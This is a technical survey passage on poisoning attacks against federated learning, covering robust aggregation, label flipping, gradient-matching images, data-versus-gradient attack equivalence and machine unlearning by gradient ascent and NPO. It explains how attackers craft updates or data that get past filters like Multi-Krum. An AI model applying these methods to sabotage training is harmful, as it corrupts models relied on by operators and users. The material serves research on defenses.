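Even with a finite coefficient, training may not reach the solution it would find without attackers. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) separate random sampling error from lasting differences between participants' data. They use ζ² for the upper bound on the average squared distance between honest participants' true gradients and the mean of those gradients. Their algorithm brings the model to a region where the squared length of the gradient is on the order of κζ², which they note matches a known lower bound.

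Inserting the smallest possible κ gives a floor proportional to αζ²/(1 − 2α). The floor is about 0.01ζ² when the attacker's share is 1%, 0.13ζ² at 10% and 2ζ² at 40%. It exists because the server cannot reliably tell attackers from honest participants with unusual data, which is the weakness that STRIKE exploits. When all honest participants draw on the same data, ζ is zero and so is the floor. But the guarantee covers only the slope of the loss, and a small slope doesn't ensure high accuracy.

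Random sampling error also helps attackers, even when everyone's data come from the same source. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), whose work Li and colleagues build on, addressed this error with momentum on the participants' side. Each honest participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one, for example 90% of the previous average plus 10% of the new gradient. If the sampling errors in successive rounds are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation to about 23% of its original size without shortening a steady gradient.

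In the *Fall of Empires* attack on the median, 12 malicious participants among 25 can shift the result by about 1.7 standard deviations on average. If the true gradient is half a standard deviation, the result points about 1.2 standard deviations the wrong way. Momentum reduces the honest variation that attackers can exploit, though they may still send whatever they like. The same gradient is then about 2.2 of the smaller standard deviations, so the result points the right way by about 0.5 of these standard deviations on average.

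Server-side momentum does not have this effect, because the server combines the updates before it applies the running average. Participant-side momentum cannot remove lasting differences between participants' data, and it responds late when the true gradient changes. Li and colleagues average the running average a second time, which roughly halves the remaining error variance when new gradients have a small weight, but adds further delay.

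### Projected gradient ascent and realistic attacker shares

For most attacks so far, researchers have assumed that the attacker controls between 5% and nearly half of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such shares are far too high for a large service. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, a 25% share would be 250 million devices. They considered up to 0.1% realistic for attackers who only tamper with training data, and up to 0.01% for those who take over devices and alter updates.

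To test whether such small groups could still do harm, they designed an attack called projected gradient ascent. A malicious participant starts from the shared model and takes ascent steps on ordinary data to raise the loss. Because repeated steps can make the total change too long, the participant shortens it to the average length of the honest updates it can observe. It then tries different scale factors and chooses the one that moves the server's result farthest from the honest average. If the server clips updates, the attacker uses exactly the maximum length, which the researchers assume it knows.

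At the realistic shares, none of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than 1% when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Accuracy also fell by less than 1% in most settings when 1% of participants were malicious. At a 10% share, some attacks did substantial harm, and the trimmed mean was no better than clipping on CIFAR-10 and worse on handwritten characters. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that simple protections are enough in production.

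They also claimed that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence is weaker. In this test, the attacker sends a vector multiplied by about 10²⁰, and they say that a single such update prevents any further learning. With 50 participants per round and a share of 0.01%, an attacker would appear in about one round in 200, and almost certainly at least once in 1,000 rounds. The reported accuracy stays high partly because the study scores each run by its best accuracy in any round. An operator could achieve that result by testing every version of the model and keeping the best one, but might end up with an unusable model if they kept the last version instead.

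The published figures for plain averaging are also inconsistent. For handwritten characters, with 0.01% of participants altering their updates, the loss is given as 10 percentage points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section. The loss was 9 points on purchase records and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Even a few points may matter because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, an operator without a reliable benchmark may never learn that the model could have been better.

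### Assumptions behind the optimistic and pessimistic results

Chen, Zhao and colleagues agree that many experiments overstate the danger. They simulated 100 participants with different data, computing power and connections, of whom 1–10% were malicious. Each round used ten participants chosen at random, and averaging was the only protection. Attacks that had worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions became unstable and depended strongly on the dataset, although several still succeeded on images and text.

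However, the published results cover only backdoors. The researchers also implemented attacks on general accuracy, including sign flipping, but left out those results because they were incomplete. Their assumption that attackers don't lengthen their updates also suits backdoors better than attacks on accuracy, because lengthening damages the model's ordinary performance. That damage would expose a backdoor, but it is the goal of an availability attack.

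Random selection weakens an attacker. If ten of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten, about a third of rounds include no attacker, and fewer than 1% include four or more. Chen and colleagues calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds, but that figure applies to one particular participant. The chance that the server picks at least one of ten cooperating attackers in each of five given rounds is about 13%, so random selection doesn't rule out a persistent group attack.

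They also argue that an attacker cannot realistically wait to see honest updates before preparing its own, because some honest participants are slow and the attacker might miss the deadline. This objection applies to STRIKE and the stronger attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, but not to PoisonedFL, which needs only the shared model.

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xie and colleagues (PoisonedFL) |
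|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share | up to 0.1% considered realistic | 1–10% | about 17% |
| Participants per round | 25–50 out of 1,000–34,000 | 10 out of 100 | 144 out of 1,440 |
| Attacker's aim in the reported tests | lower accuracy | backdoor | lower accuracy |
| How they score an attack | best accuracy in any round | average over the last tenth of rounds | error of the final model |

Different assumptions about the attacker's share probably explain most of the disagreement. PoisonedFL assumes one fake participant for every five genuine ones, which is easy to arrange if opening an account costs almost nothing. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service blocks mass registration of fake accounts, so an attacker must take over real devices or buy them at about $25 each. A 0.01% share of a billion phones would then cost $2.5 million, not counting the engineering work to keep the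 malicious software running undetected. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone able to reach a double-digit share, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well.

These arguments depend on the size of the service. In a service with 10,000 participants, the hardware for a 1% share would cost about $2,500. A training run open to anyone cannot rely on controlled registration, so the optimistic figures for the attacker's share do not apply to it.

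Operators may also lack the recommended protections. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. The reassuring results that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for clipping and robust rules do not apply to an operator who uses neither.

Banks or hospitals that train a model together form a much smaller group, usually of no more than 100 participants, and all of them contribute in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation of updates unlikely there because the organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software. But in a group of ten, each organisation has a 10% share, and a sign error in one organisation's training code would have the same effect as an attack. If the server clipped that organisation's updates to the length of the honest ones, and the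 honest updates pointed in similar directions, the error would only slow training.

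## Producing a reversed gradient with training data

An attacker who can only supply training data, for example by posting images that a company later collects, cannot choose the model's updates directly. The harm the attacker can do depends on which gradients that data can produce.

### Flipped labels compared with ascent

The simplest poisoned example is an ordinary one with the wrong label. In two-class logistic regression, we can compare its effect exactly with that of ascent. If p is the probability that the model gives to the true label of an example with features x, an ascent step changes the parameters by −η(1 − p)x, as before. If the attacker flips the label, the loss becomes −log(1 − p) and its gradient is px, so an ordinary descent step changes the parameters by −ηpx. Both steps move the parameters in the same direction, but generally by different amounts.

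| Probability p of the true label | Strength of ascent, 1 − p | Strength of a flipped label, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Updates get larger as the model gets worse under gradient ascent, but smaller under label flipping. In the earlier example, with a single feature of value 1, η = 0.1 and a starting probability of 99%, repeated steps on the flipped label lower the probability to 50% in fewer than 60 steps, then take about a thousand more to reach 1%. Ascent follows the reverse pattern, slow at first and then fast. After another thousand steps, the loss on the true label is about 5.3 under label flipping, compared with about 105 under ascent.

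Correctly labeled examples further limit the effect of label flipping. If a share α of otherwise identical examples have flipped labels, the gradients from the correct and flipped labels cancel when the model's probability for the right answer is p = 1 − α. With 10% of labels flipped, the model therefore settles at 90% confidence in the right answer. It answers wrongly only when more than half of the labels are flipped.

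A participant who sends reversed gradients can overcome a small share by scaling them up, but an attacker who only flips labels can't scale the effect of each flip, because flipping a label adds the same vector, x, to the example's gradient whatever the parameters are. This may be one reason mislabelled data did much less harm than tripled, reversed updates in the FedReason experiment.

### The gradients that data can produce

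An attacker who can also choose the features has more control over the gradient. In logistic regression, larger feature values can lengthen the gradient, but they also change the model's prediction. If the model already predicts the poisoned label, larger values raise the probability it assigns to that label, and beyond some point the gradient shrinks.

If z is the score the model gives to the label on a poisoned example, the inner product of that example's gradient with the parameters θ is −z/(1 + e^z), which is never below −0.278. The same limit applies to the average gradient of any number of poisoned examples.

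Suppose all honest examples are identical and the model gives their true label a probability of 1%, which corresponds to a score of −4.6. The reversed honest gradient then has an inner product with θ of 0.99 × (−4.6), or about −4.55, so poisoned data can't produce more than about 6% of this vector, whatever features the attacker chooses. Poisoned data can start the ascent while the model is still right, because the score is then positive and the limit doesn't restrict the attacker, but it can't sustain the ascent once the model is this wrong.

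To hold the model at a low probability, the poisoned gradients must also cancel the honest ones, so a minimum share of the data must be poisoned. The table gives this share for the same example, assuming the attacker can make features arbitrarily large.

| Probability of the right answer that the attacker wants | Smallest share of poisoned examples |
|---|---|
| 49% | 7% |
| 45% | 28% |
| 40% | 47% |
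| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 94% |

A participant who sends gradients to an averaging server could reach any of these probabilities with any share. Lu, Kamath and Yu derived a threshold of this kind for several popular models and found that data poisoning can reach certain target parameters only if the share of poisoned data exceeds it.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, but counting adjustable values gives a rough idea of the restriction. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 of them, while the main network in their experiments has 1.6 million parameters. By this count, an attacker would need more than 500 images to have as many adjustable values as the gradient has entries. Even then, pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and some gradients might remain impossible to produce. However, an approximation of a malicious gradient is enough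 if it still does harm.

### An equivalence for convex losses

Under some conditions, data can bring a model to the same end point as a gradient attack. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each user n trains a local model θₙ and the server maintains a shared model ρ. In one version, training minimises the sum over all users of

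Lₙ(θₙ) + λ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

where Lₙ is the loss on the user's own data. The second term, whose weight is λ here, keeps the local and shared models close together. Each user reports only the gradient of this term with respect to ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θₙ).

The theorem assumes that every user's loss is convex, that the server's learning rate is constant and that the attacker's gradients converge to a fixed vector. It also assumes that a user who supplies enough examples labelled by some model will obtain a local model very close to it, whatever data the other users provide. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition. Under these assumptions, if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients, some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

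The proof converts the gradient attack into data in two steps:

1. Find a false local model that would make an honest user report the attack's final gradient. If the target is θ† and the final gradient is g, the false model is θ† − g/(2λ).
2. Label a large number of examples with the false model. Training on them gives the attacker's local model nearly the required parameters, so the shared model ends near the target.

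For example, let λ be 1/2, and suppose nine honest users have so much data that their one-parameter local models stay at 3. The attacker wants the shared parameter to be 0. At 0, the honest users' gradients add up to −27, so the attacker must contribute a gradient of 27. It can do this with a false local model of −27, because 0 − (−27) = 27. The shared model is the average of the ten local models, which is then 0.

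The false model has to be extreme because it must outweigh nine honest ones. In linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that a single poisoned example is enough, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. A basic check for outliers could catch such an example. The attacker could instead use many examples of ordinary size, but the number needed would also grow with the square of the number of users.

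In an experiment on handwritten digits, 2,000 poisoned examples steered the shared model towards labelling each digit as the next one, even though ten honest users had 60,000 examples between them. The corresponding gradient attack failed when the penalty used the distance between models instead of its square. This change caps the length of each user's gradient, much like norm clipping.

The theorem is consistent with the minimum shares in the previous example because it puts no limit on the amount of poisoned data. It also concerns only where training ends, so it does not apply to ascent that keeps raising the loss and never settles. Nor does it apply to deep networks, because their losses are not convex and swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no single set of parameters can be recovered from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues note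 that the theory still applies if training changes only the last layer, provided the attacker can create inputs with the internal representations the attack needs.

### Images that imitate malicious gradients

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether data could make a whole neural network useless. They used gradient matching, which adjusts training examples until their gradient resembles a chosen vector. Earlier attackers had used it to reconstruct private training examples from observed gradients, or to make a model misclassify particular images. There, the chosen gradient comes from real data, so the search has a solution or at least a realistic target, whereas a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image.

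At every training step, the attacker in this study estimates the honest gradient from separate data and computes one of three malicious vectors. The ascent vector reverses the average gradient. The orthogonal vector makes the average perpendicular to the honest gradient, which should stall training. The third vector is the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, sized to move the server's result as far as possible. The attacker then adjusts a new set of images so that their gradient imitates the vector, and adds them to the batch.

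The researchers trained a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and ran each setting four times. When the attacker sent malicious gradients directly and the server took a plain average, a 1% share was enough for all three attacks to keep accuracy at about 10%, the level of random guessing.

The results were different when the poison was delivered through training data. At a 1% share, images that imitated the ascent or orthogonal vector slowed training slightly at most, while images that imitated the small shift made training diverge in three of the four runs. Larger shares strengthened the effects, but images that imitated ascent still only slowed this network's training.

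The attacker's search method may explain part of this difference. For ascent, the attacker searched for images that would lower the cosine between the average gradient and the honest one. If the poisoned images have a 1% share and already produce an exactly reversed gradient, the cosine stays at 1 until that gradient is 99 times as long as an honest one, then jumps to −1. Before that point, the cosine gives the search no guidance on lengthening the gradient. For the small shift, the search measured the distance to a specific vector, so every move towards the right length reduced that distance. A better search might therefore make imitated ascent more harmful than these results suggest.

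With Adam, the data attacks only slowed training. The table gives the network's highest accuracy on held-out images, with the epoch in brackets.

| Share of poisoned images | Imitated ascent | Imitated orthogonal vector | Imitated small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
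| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

With a 20% share, imitated ascent lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, and the network took more than eight times as many epochs to reach its best result. For a model that is expensive to train, the delay could matter more than the lost accuracy.

Malicious gradients sent directly still reduced the network to guessing under Adam, even at a 1% share. This fits the earlier calculation, in which Adam takes full steps uphill once an attack reverses the average gradient. The gradients imitated with training data probably didn't reverse the average often enough.

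The researchers also tested Multi-Krum, set to tolerate a 10% share of attackers. The table shows the network's best accuracy when the attacker sent gradients directly, alongside the fraction of poisoned images that passed the filter in the data attack.

| Attacker's share | Vector | Accuracy, gradients sent directly | Poisoned images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ascent | 65.1% | 0% |
| 1% | Small shift | 41.7% | 92% |
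| 5% | Ascent | 63.2% | 0.02% |
| 5% | Small shift | 15.0% | 91% |
| 10% | Ascent | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | Small shift | 10.4% | 97% |
| 20% | Ascent | 10.1% | 91% |
| 20% | Small shift | 9.9% | 87% |

At a 5% share, Multi-Krum blocked nearly all the images that imitated ascent but accepted most of those that imitated the small shift, and these also reduced accuracy drastically. However, a high acceptance rate did not always lead to serious damage. At a 20% share, there were more attackers than the filter was set to tolerate, and most poisoned images of either type passed.

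The ranking of the attacks also depends on the network. Bouaziz and colleagues repeated the data attacks, using Adam, on a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. On this network, imitated ascent and the imitated orthogonal vector did reduce the model to guessing when the share of poisoned data was high enough, while the small shift only slowed training. The attacks needed larger shares than on the convolutional network. A failure on one network therefore doesn't show that data can't reproduce a damaging ascent.

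The attack did the most damage when pixel values could be any number, less when they had to be valid colours, and least when each poisoned image had to stay very close to a real one. Keeping the best version of the model instead of the last one limited the damage. Since the trainer computes the gradients, it could also cap the length of each example's gradient before averaging, which is a form of gradient shaping. This would remove the advantage of images that produce unusually long gradients, but the study didn't test it.

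The results show that valid images can make a neural network useless even at a 1% share, but not that someone who posts images online could do it. That person usually has one chance to supply data and can't see the model's parameters, whereas the attacker in the study sees them and makes new images at every step. In the version published in 2025, Bouaziz and colleagues call these assumptions impractical for now. But they estimate that attackers could control much more than a fraction of a percent of data collected online, since automated accounts make up an estimated 5–15% of users on some platforms.

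### When plain averaging copes better with wrong labels

Against an attacker who can only change labels, a robust aggregation rule may do more harm than the attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li et al., 2024) studies participants who follow the training procedure honestly but hold mislabelled data. It defines D as the largest distance between any honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient, and A as the largest distance between any poisoned participant's gradient and that same average. A has no limit for a Byzantine participant, but the paper proves that for label poisoning in softmax regression (logistic regression extended to more than two classes), A is bounded by the size of the features and the number of classes.

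They then bounded the average squared length of the honest gradient after long training. The bound is proportional to α²A² with plain averaging and to α²D²/(1 − 2α)² with the trimmed mean. If participants hold very different data, D is about as large as A, and plain averaging has the lowest possible error up to a constant factor, whatever the attacker share. The trimmed mean has a similar bound when attackers are few, but at a 40% share the factor 1/(1 − 2α)² makes its bound 25 times as large as plain averaging's, apart from constants.

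Peng and colleagues tested this with ten participants, one of whom had wrong labels. When each participant held a single class of images, plain averaging gave the highest accuracy of the rules they compared, though accuracy was still lower than without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean failed in this setting. When only one participant holds a class, a rule that discards unusual updates can discard everything the model would learn about that class.

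When participants had similar data, plain averaging lost its advantage and was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression on handwritten digits. The case for averaging therefore holds only when participants' data differ greatly and the attacker leaves the features unchanged. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker changes the images, which can make A much larger, and plain averaging failed against it at a 1% share.

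### Training loss and performance on new data

If a server uses a good robust rule, attackers who can send arbitrary vectors may do little more damage to the training objective than attackers who can only poison data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the lowest loss that training can guarantee against each type of attacker. It considers losses whose gradient can be small only near the minimum loss, which is a somewhat weaker condition than strong convexity. The unavoidable excess loss is proportional to αζ² in both cases, where ζ² again measures how much honest participants' gradients differ because of their data.

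A robust rule restricts attackers to updates that an honest participant with unusual data could have sent, and an attacker can produce these updates by training on such data. The result concerns the worst case and ignores constant factors, so a particular data attack may still do much less harm than a particular gradient attack.

The 2024 analysis also compared concentrating the poisoned data in some participants with spreading it across all of them. Attackers who control 10% of all examples, for instance, could control all the data of 10% of participants or 10% of each participant's data. Concentrated poisoning causes an error proportional to the differences between participants, while spread-out poisoning causes one proportional to the variation within each participant's data. Concentrated poisoning is therefore worse when participants differ greatly.

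Low training loss doesn't guarantee good performance on new data, and Byzantine attackers can have an advantage in harming that performance. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much a trained model can change when one honest training example changes. A large change means the model may depend on accidents of its training data. They analysed a rule that drops as many updates as there are attackers, chosen so that the remaining updates agree as closely as possible, and then averages the rest.

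Suppose f of n participants are malicious. With a convex loss, data poisoning adds instability proportional to f/(n − f). When at least a third of participants are Byzantine, they can add instability at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows much faster as f approaches n/2. Boudou and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the gap between training loss and loss on new data differs between the two attacks in the same way. Ignoring constant factors, that gap is at least twice as large under the Byzantine attack when a third of participants are malicious, and about five times as large when 49 of 100 are.

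In the constructed attack, half of the honest participants push a parameter up and half push it down. The Byzantine participants push in the same direction as one half, with a value at least twice as large. The group that agrees most closely then consists of the Byzantine participants and members of that half, so the server discards every update from the other half. The Byzantine participants also watch the honest updates for a sign that one particular training example has changed, and switch direction if it has. That single example then determines which way the model moves. Poisoned participants can't react like this because they choose their data before training starts.

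The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is when fewer than a third of participants are malicious. In simulations of the same problem with 15 participants, the Byzantine attack produced the larger gap for every number of attackers from one to seven. However, the problem is designed to make a single example matter as much as possible, so we can't infer from these simulations how large the gap would be for an ordinary image classifier.

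Boudou and colleagues point out that the 2022 equivalence theorem applies only to servers that use plain averaging, so their result doesn't contradict it. They suggest requiring participants to commit to a dataset before training and to prove cryptographically that each update comes from it, without revealing the data. This would stop participants from sending an arbitrary reversed gradient or making the new images that Bouaziz and colleagues' attack requires at each step. An attacker could still commit to a poisoned dataset, so the server would also need a robust aggregation rule.

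## Unlearning by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on the forget set saves nearly all the computation of retraining. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining an 18-layer image classifier took 43 minutes, while gradient ascent took about 8 seconds. Ascent can bring a model close to the retrained one, but the method has no built-in stopping point, and further steps damage the model just as an attacker's would.

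### Training as a sum of steps

Ascent looks like a natural way to erase data because training is a sum of steps, some of which came from that data. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, write the final parameters as

θ_final = θ_initial + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

where each Δ is the change from one batch of examples. In their method, amnesiac unlearning, the operator stores these changes during training, along with a list of the examples in each batch. When someone asks for deletion, the operator subtracts the changes from every batch that contained that person's data. In plain gradient descent each Δ is −ηg, so subtracting it adds ηg. This is an ascent step that uses the gradient from the original training run.

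The method needs a lot of storage, about 14 gigabytes per stored change for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number. Subtracting a batch's change also removes what the model learned from the other examples in that batch. If the operator must delete a random 1% of the examples and each batch holds 64, about 47% of the batches contain at least one example to delete. For 10%, the share rises to 99.9%, so the operator would subtract almost all of the training. Graves and colleagues consider the method best suited to removing a single person's record.

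Even with stored changes the result is not exact, because every later step started from parameters that the deleted data had already moved. Suppose the retain loss is θ²/2, the forget loss is (θ − 1)²/2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Training starts at θ = 4 and takes three steps:

1. A retain step moves θ from 4 to 2.
2. A forget step moves it from 2 to 1.5.
3. A retain step moves it from 1.5 to 0.75.

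Without the forget step, training would have ended at 1. Subtracting the stored change of −0.5 gives 1.25, which is too high because the last retain step had already halved the forget step's effect.

Ordinary gradient ascent stores nothing and uses the gradient at the current parameters instead of the old one. In this example, the substitution reverses the direction of the step. The forget gradient was 1 when training used it, but at θ = 0.75 it is −0.25, so an ascent step moves the parameter to 0.625, farther from 1. The difference between the two gradients, 1.25, equals the curvature of the forget loss multiplied by the distance the parameter has moved since, so the substitution is accurate only if the parameters have hardly moved or the forget loss is nearly flat. In a classifier, the current gradient is often far too small as well, because the model has already learned the example.

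*Unrolling SGD* (2021) used a Taylor series to separate these effects and derived a method that removes data with a single gradient. To measure the method's accuracy, the paper proposed the unlearning error as a substitute for comparing the result with a perfectly unlearned model, since an operator who had that model wouldn't need the method. It also proposed a training loss that keeps this error small, which helps only if the operator uses it before anyone asks for a deletion.

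### How ascent approaches the retrained model and passes it

For a model that has finished training, ascent has a better justification than the idea of undoing old steps. Let g_R and g_F be the gradients of the average loss on the retain set and the forget set, and let |R| and |F| be the numbers of examples in them. At a minimum of the loss on all the data, with no penalty on the size of the parameters, the total gradient is zero:

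|R| g_R + |F| g_F = 0

The two gradients, weighted by size, cancel. Solving for g_F and inserting the result into the ascent step gives

θ + ηg_F = θ − η(|R|/|F|) g_R

The first ascent step on the forget set is therefore a descent step on the retain set, with the learning rate multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. The forget set had kept the parameters away from the best values for the retain set, and the ascent step moves them towards those values.

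With the same two losses and 10% of the data in the forget set, training on all the data ends at θ = 0.1, where the retain gradient is 0.1 and the forget gradient is −0.9. Retraining on the retain set alone would give θ = 0. Repeated ascent on the forget set with η = 0.05 has the following effect.

| Ascent steps | θ | Retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.00003 | 0.49 |
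| 5 | −0.15 | 0.011 | 0.66 |
| 10 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| 50 | −9.3 | 43 | 53 |

After two steps, the model almost matches the retrained one. After five, it is farther from the retrained model than it was at the start, and after fifty, it is useless on the retained data. The operator applies the same formula to the same data at every step, so the updates that first unlearn the data eventually poison the model if they continue.

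The forget loss keeps rising throughout. It should have stopped at 0.5, the retrained model's loss on the forget set, but the operator can't know that number without retraining.

A smaller forget set makes overshooting more likely. If the forget set is 1% of the data, training ends at θ = 0.01, and the first ascent step moves the parameter to about −0.04, four times as far from 0 as it was before the step. The ratio of sizes is now 99, so the step acts on the retain loss like a descent step with a learning rate of 4.95, well above the limit of 2 for this curvature. An operator who erases a few records from a large dataset must therefore use very small steps.

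No single learning rate is right for a model with many parameters. Reaching the retrained model in one step along a direction where the retain loss has curvature λ requires a learning rate of |F|/(|R|λ). If 10% of the training data is to be forgotten, that is about 0.011 at a curvature of 10 and 1.1 at a curvature of 0.1. A learning rate small enough for the high-curvature directions barely changes the model along the low-curvature ones. Some unlearning methods correct for this by using the Hessian, but Zhang and colleagues point out that computing it is intractable for large language models.

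The cancellation argument also becomes much weaker when a network has memorised its training data. Both gradients are then close to zero, so they still cancel, but an ascent step barely moves the model. After enough steps for the forget gradient to grow, ascent may no longer reduce the loss on the retained data.

### Collapse in language models

Language models trained by ascent also improve briefly and then deteriorate. Zhang and colleagues call the breakdown of their Llama-2-7B model catastrophic collapse. The invented biographies in that experiment came from TOFU, a benchmark Maini and colleagues released in 2024 with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The standard tasks are to erase 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and the dataset is small enough for researchers to train a comparison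 model without the erased biographies.

TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with the retrained model's. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below 0.05 before dropping close to zero.

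Forget quality falls along with general usefulness because the target is a retrained model, which would still write fluent answers about the erased authors but get the facts wrong. A model that produces gibberish is further from that target. However, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, and the test is less likely to find one on the 1% task, which has just 40 questions. The larger tasks may therefore seem harder partly because the test is more sensitive on them.

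Adding ordinary descent on the retain set didn't prevent the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also tested a small classifier on artificial data, where they could measure the distance to the retrained model directly. Within 1,200 steps of ascent, the classifier's predictions on the forget set came very close to the retrained model's, but its predictions on the retain set diverged as the steps continued, with or without the added descent.

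### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. NPO keeps only the rejected answers and treats the forget set as a collection of them. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss to minimise is

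L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero, whereas ascent in effect minimises log r, which has no lower limit. The gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so NPO's first step is ordinary gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight goes to zero and the example stops changing the model.

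| Ratio r | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 0 | 0.02 |

Ratios as small as 10⁻²⁰ are ordinary for whole answers because the probabilities of the individual words multiply. If each of 20 words becomes ten times less likely, the answer becomes 10²⁰ times less likely. A smaller β delays the slowdown, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

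In logistic regression, the shrinking weight makes NPO drift logarithmically with the number of steps, while ascent drifts linearly. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies a linear drift by 100 but only roughly doubles a logarithmic one. NPO's drift still has no natural end and can pass the retrained model. This is because the weight vanishes when the answer has become very unlikely, not when it is as likely as the retrained model would make it. The slower drift does give the operator more time to stop.

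On TOFU, some older methods also reached a forget quality above 0.05 when erasing 1% of the authors. At 5%, only versions of NPO did. At 10%, NPO with added descent on the retain set was the only method that forgot meaningfully and left the model largely intact. It was still the only one to forget meaningfully at 20% and 30%. It needed a larger weight on the retain set at 50%, and Zhang and colleagues got it to work even at 90% with suitable weights.

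The added descent improved both forgetting and usefulness, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the descent preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so that the model behaves as a retrained one would.

The comparison used the epoch where each method had its highest forget quality, which an operator couldn't identify without a retrained model. This probably favours gradient ascent, because its forget quality peaks only briefly, while NPO's stays level for several epochs. NPO's lead might have been larger at a fixed stopping time.

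### Rankings in later benchmarks

NPO doesn't always outperform gradient ascent in newer tests on TOFU. Bai and colleagues erased 10% of the authors from Llama-2-7B and scored each method on usefulness and forgetting.

| Method | Usefulness | Forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, with descent on the retain set | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
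| NPO, with descent on the retain set | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Maximum uncertainty, with descent on the retain set | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Ascent with descent on the retain set has a higher average than NPO here, mainly because of how the test scores forgetting. The score rises as the model's answers become less like the original ones, with no comparison to a retrained model, so even the version of ascent with zero usefulness scores 0.95. Overshooting therefore raises the score, although TOFU's original measure penalises it. Ascent with descent on the retain set was also erratic, with a usefulness of 0.29 when erasing 5% of the authors and 0.50 when erasing 10%, although the larger task should be harder.

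The best of these methods trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. This gives training a definite end point, which ascent and NPO lack, and may explain why the method kept the model more useful.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that NPO reduced usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11 when erasing 5% of the authors. Bai and colleagues measured 0.57 on the same task when they combined NPO with descent on the retain set. Zhou and colleagues apparently ran NPO without that descent, which may account for most of the difference, although the two groups also score usefulness differently.

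Part of the damage comes from forgetting words that hold no private information. If an answer gives an author's birthplace, only the city's name needs to be forgotten, but ascent and NPO make every word less likely. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to pick out the unwanted words and applied NPO to those alone, but usefulness still fell by 74%. They suspect that NPO can lower a word's probability by raising the scores of all other words, which distorts the model's language. Their method lowers the scores of the unwanted words directly and trains normally on the rest of the answer. It removed the unwanted information about as well as NPO and preserved most of the model's usefulness.

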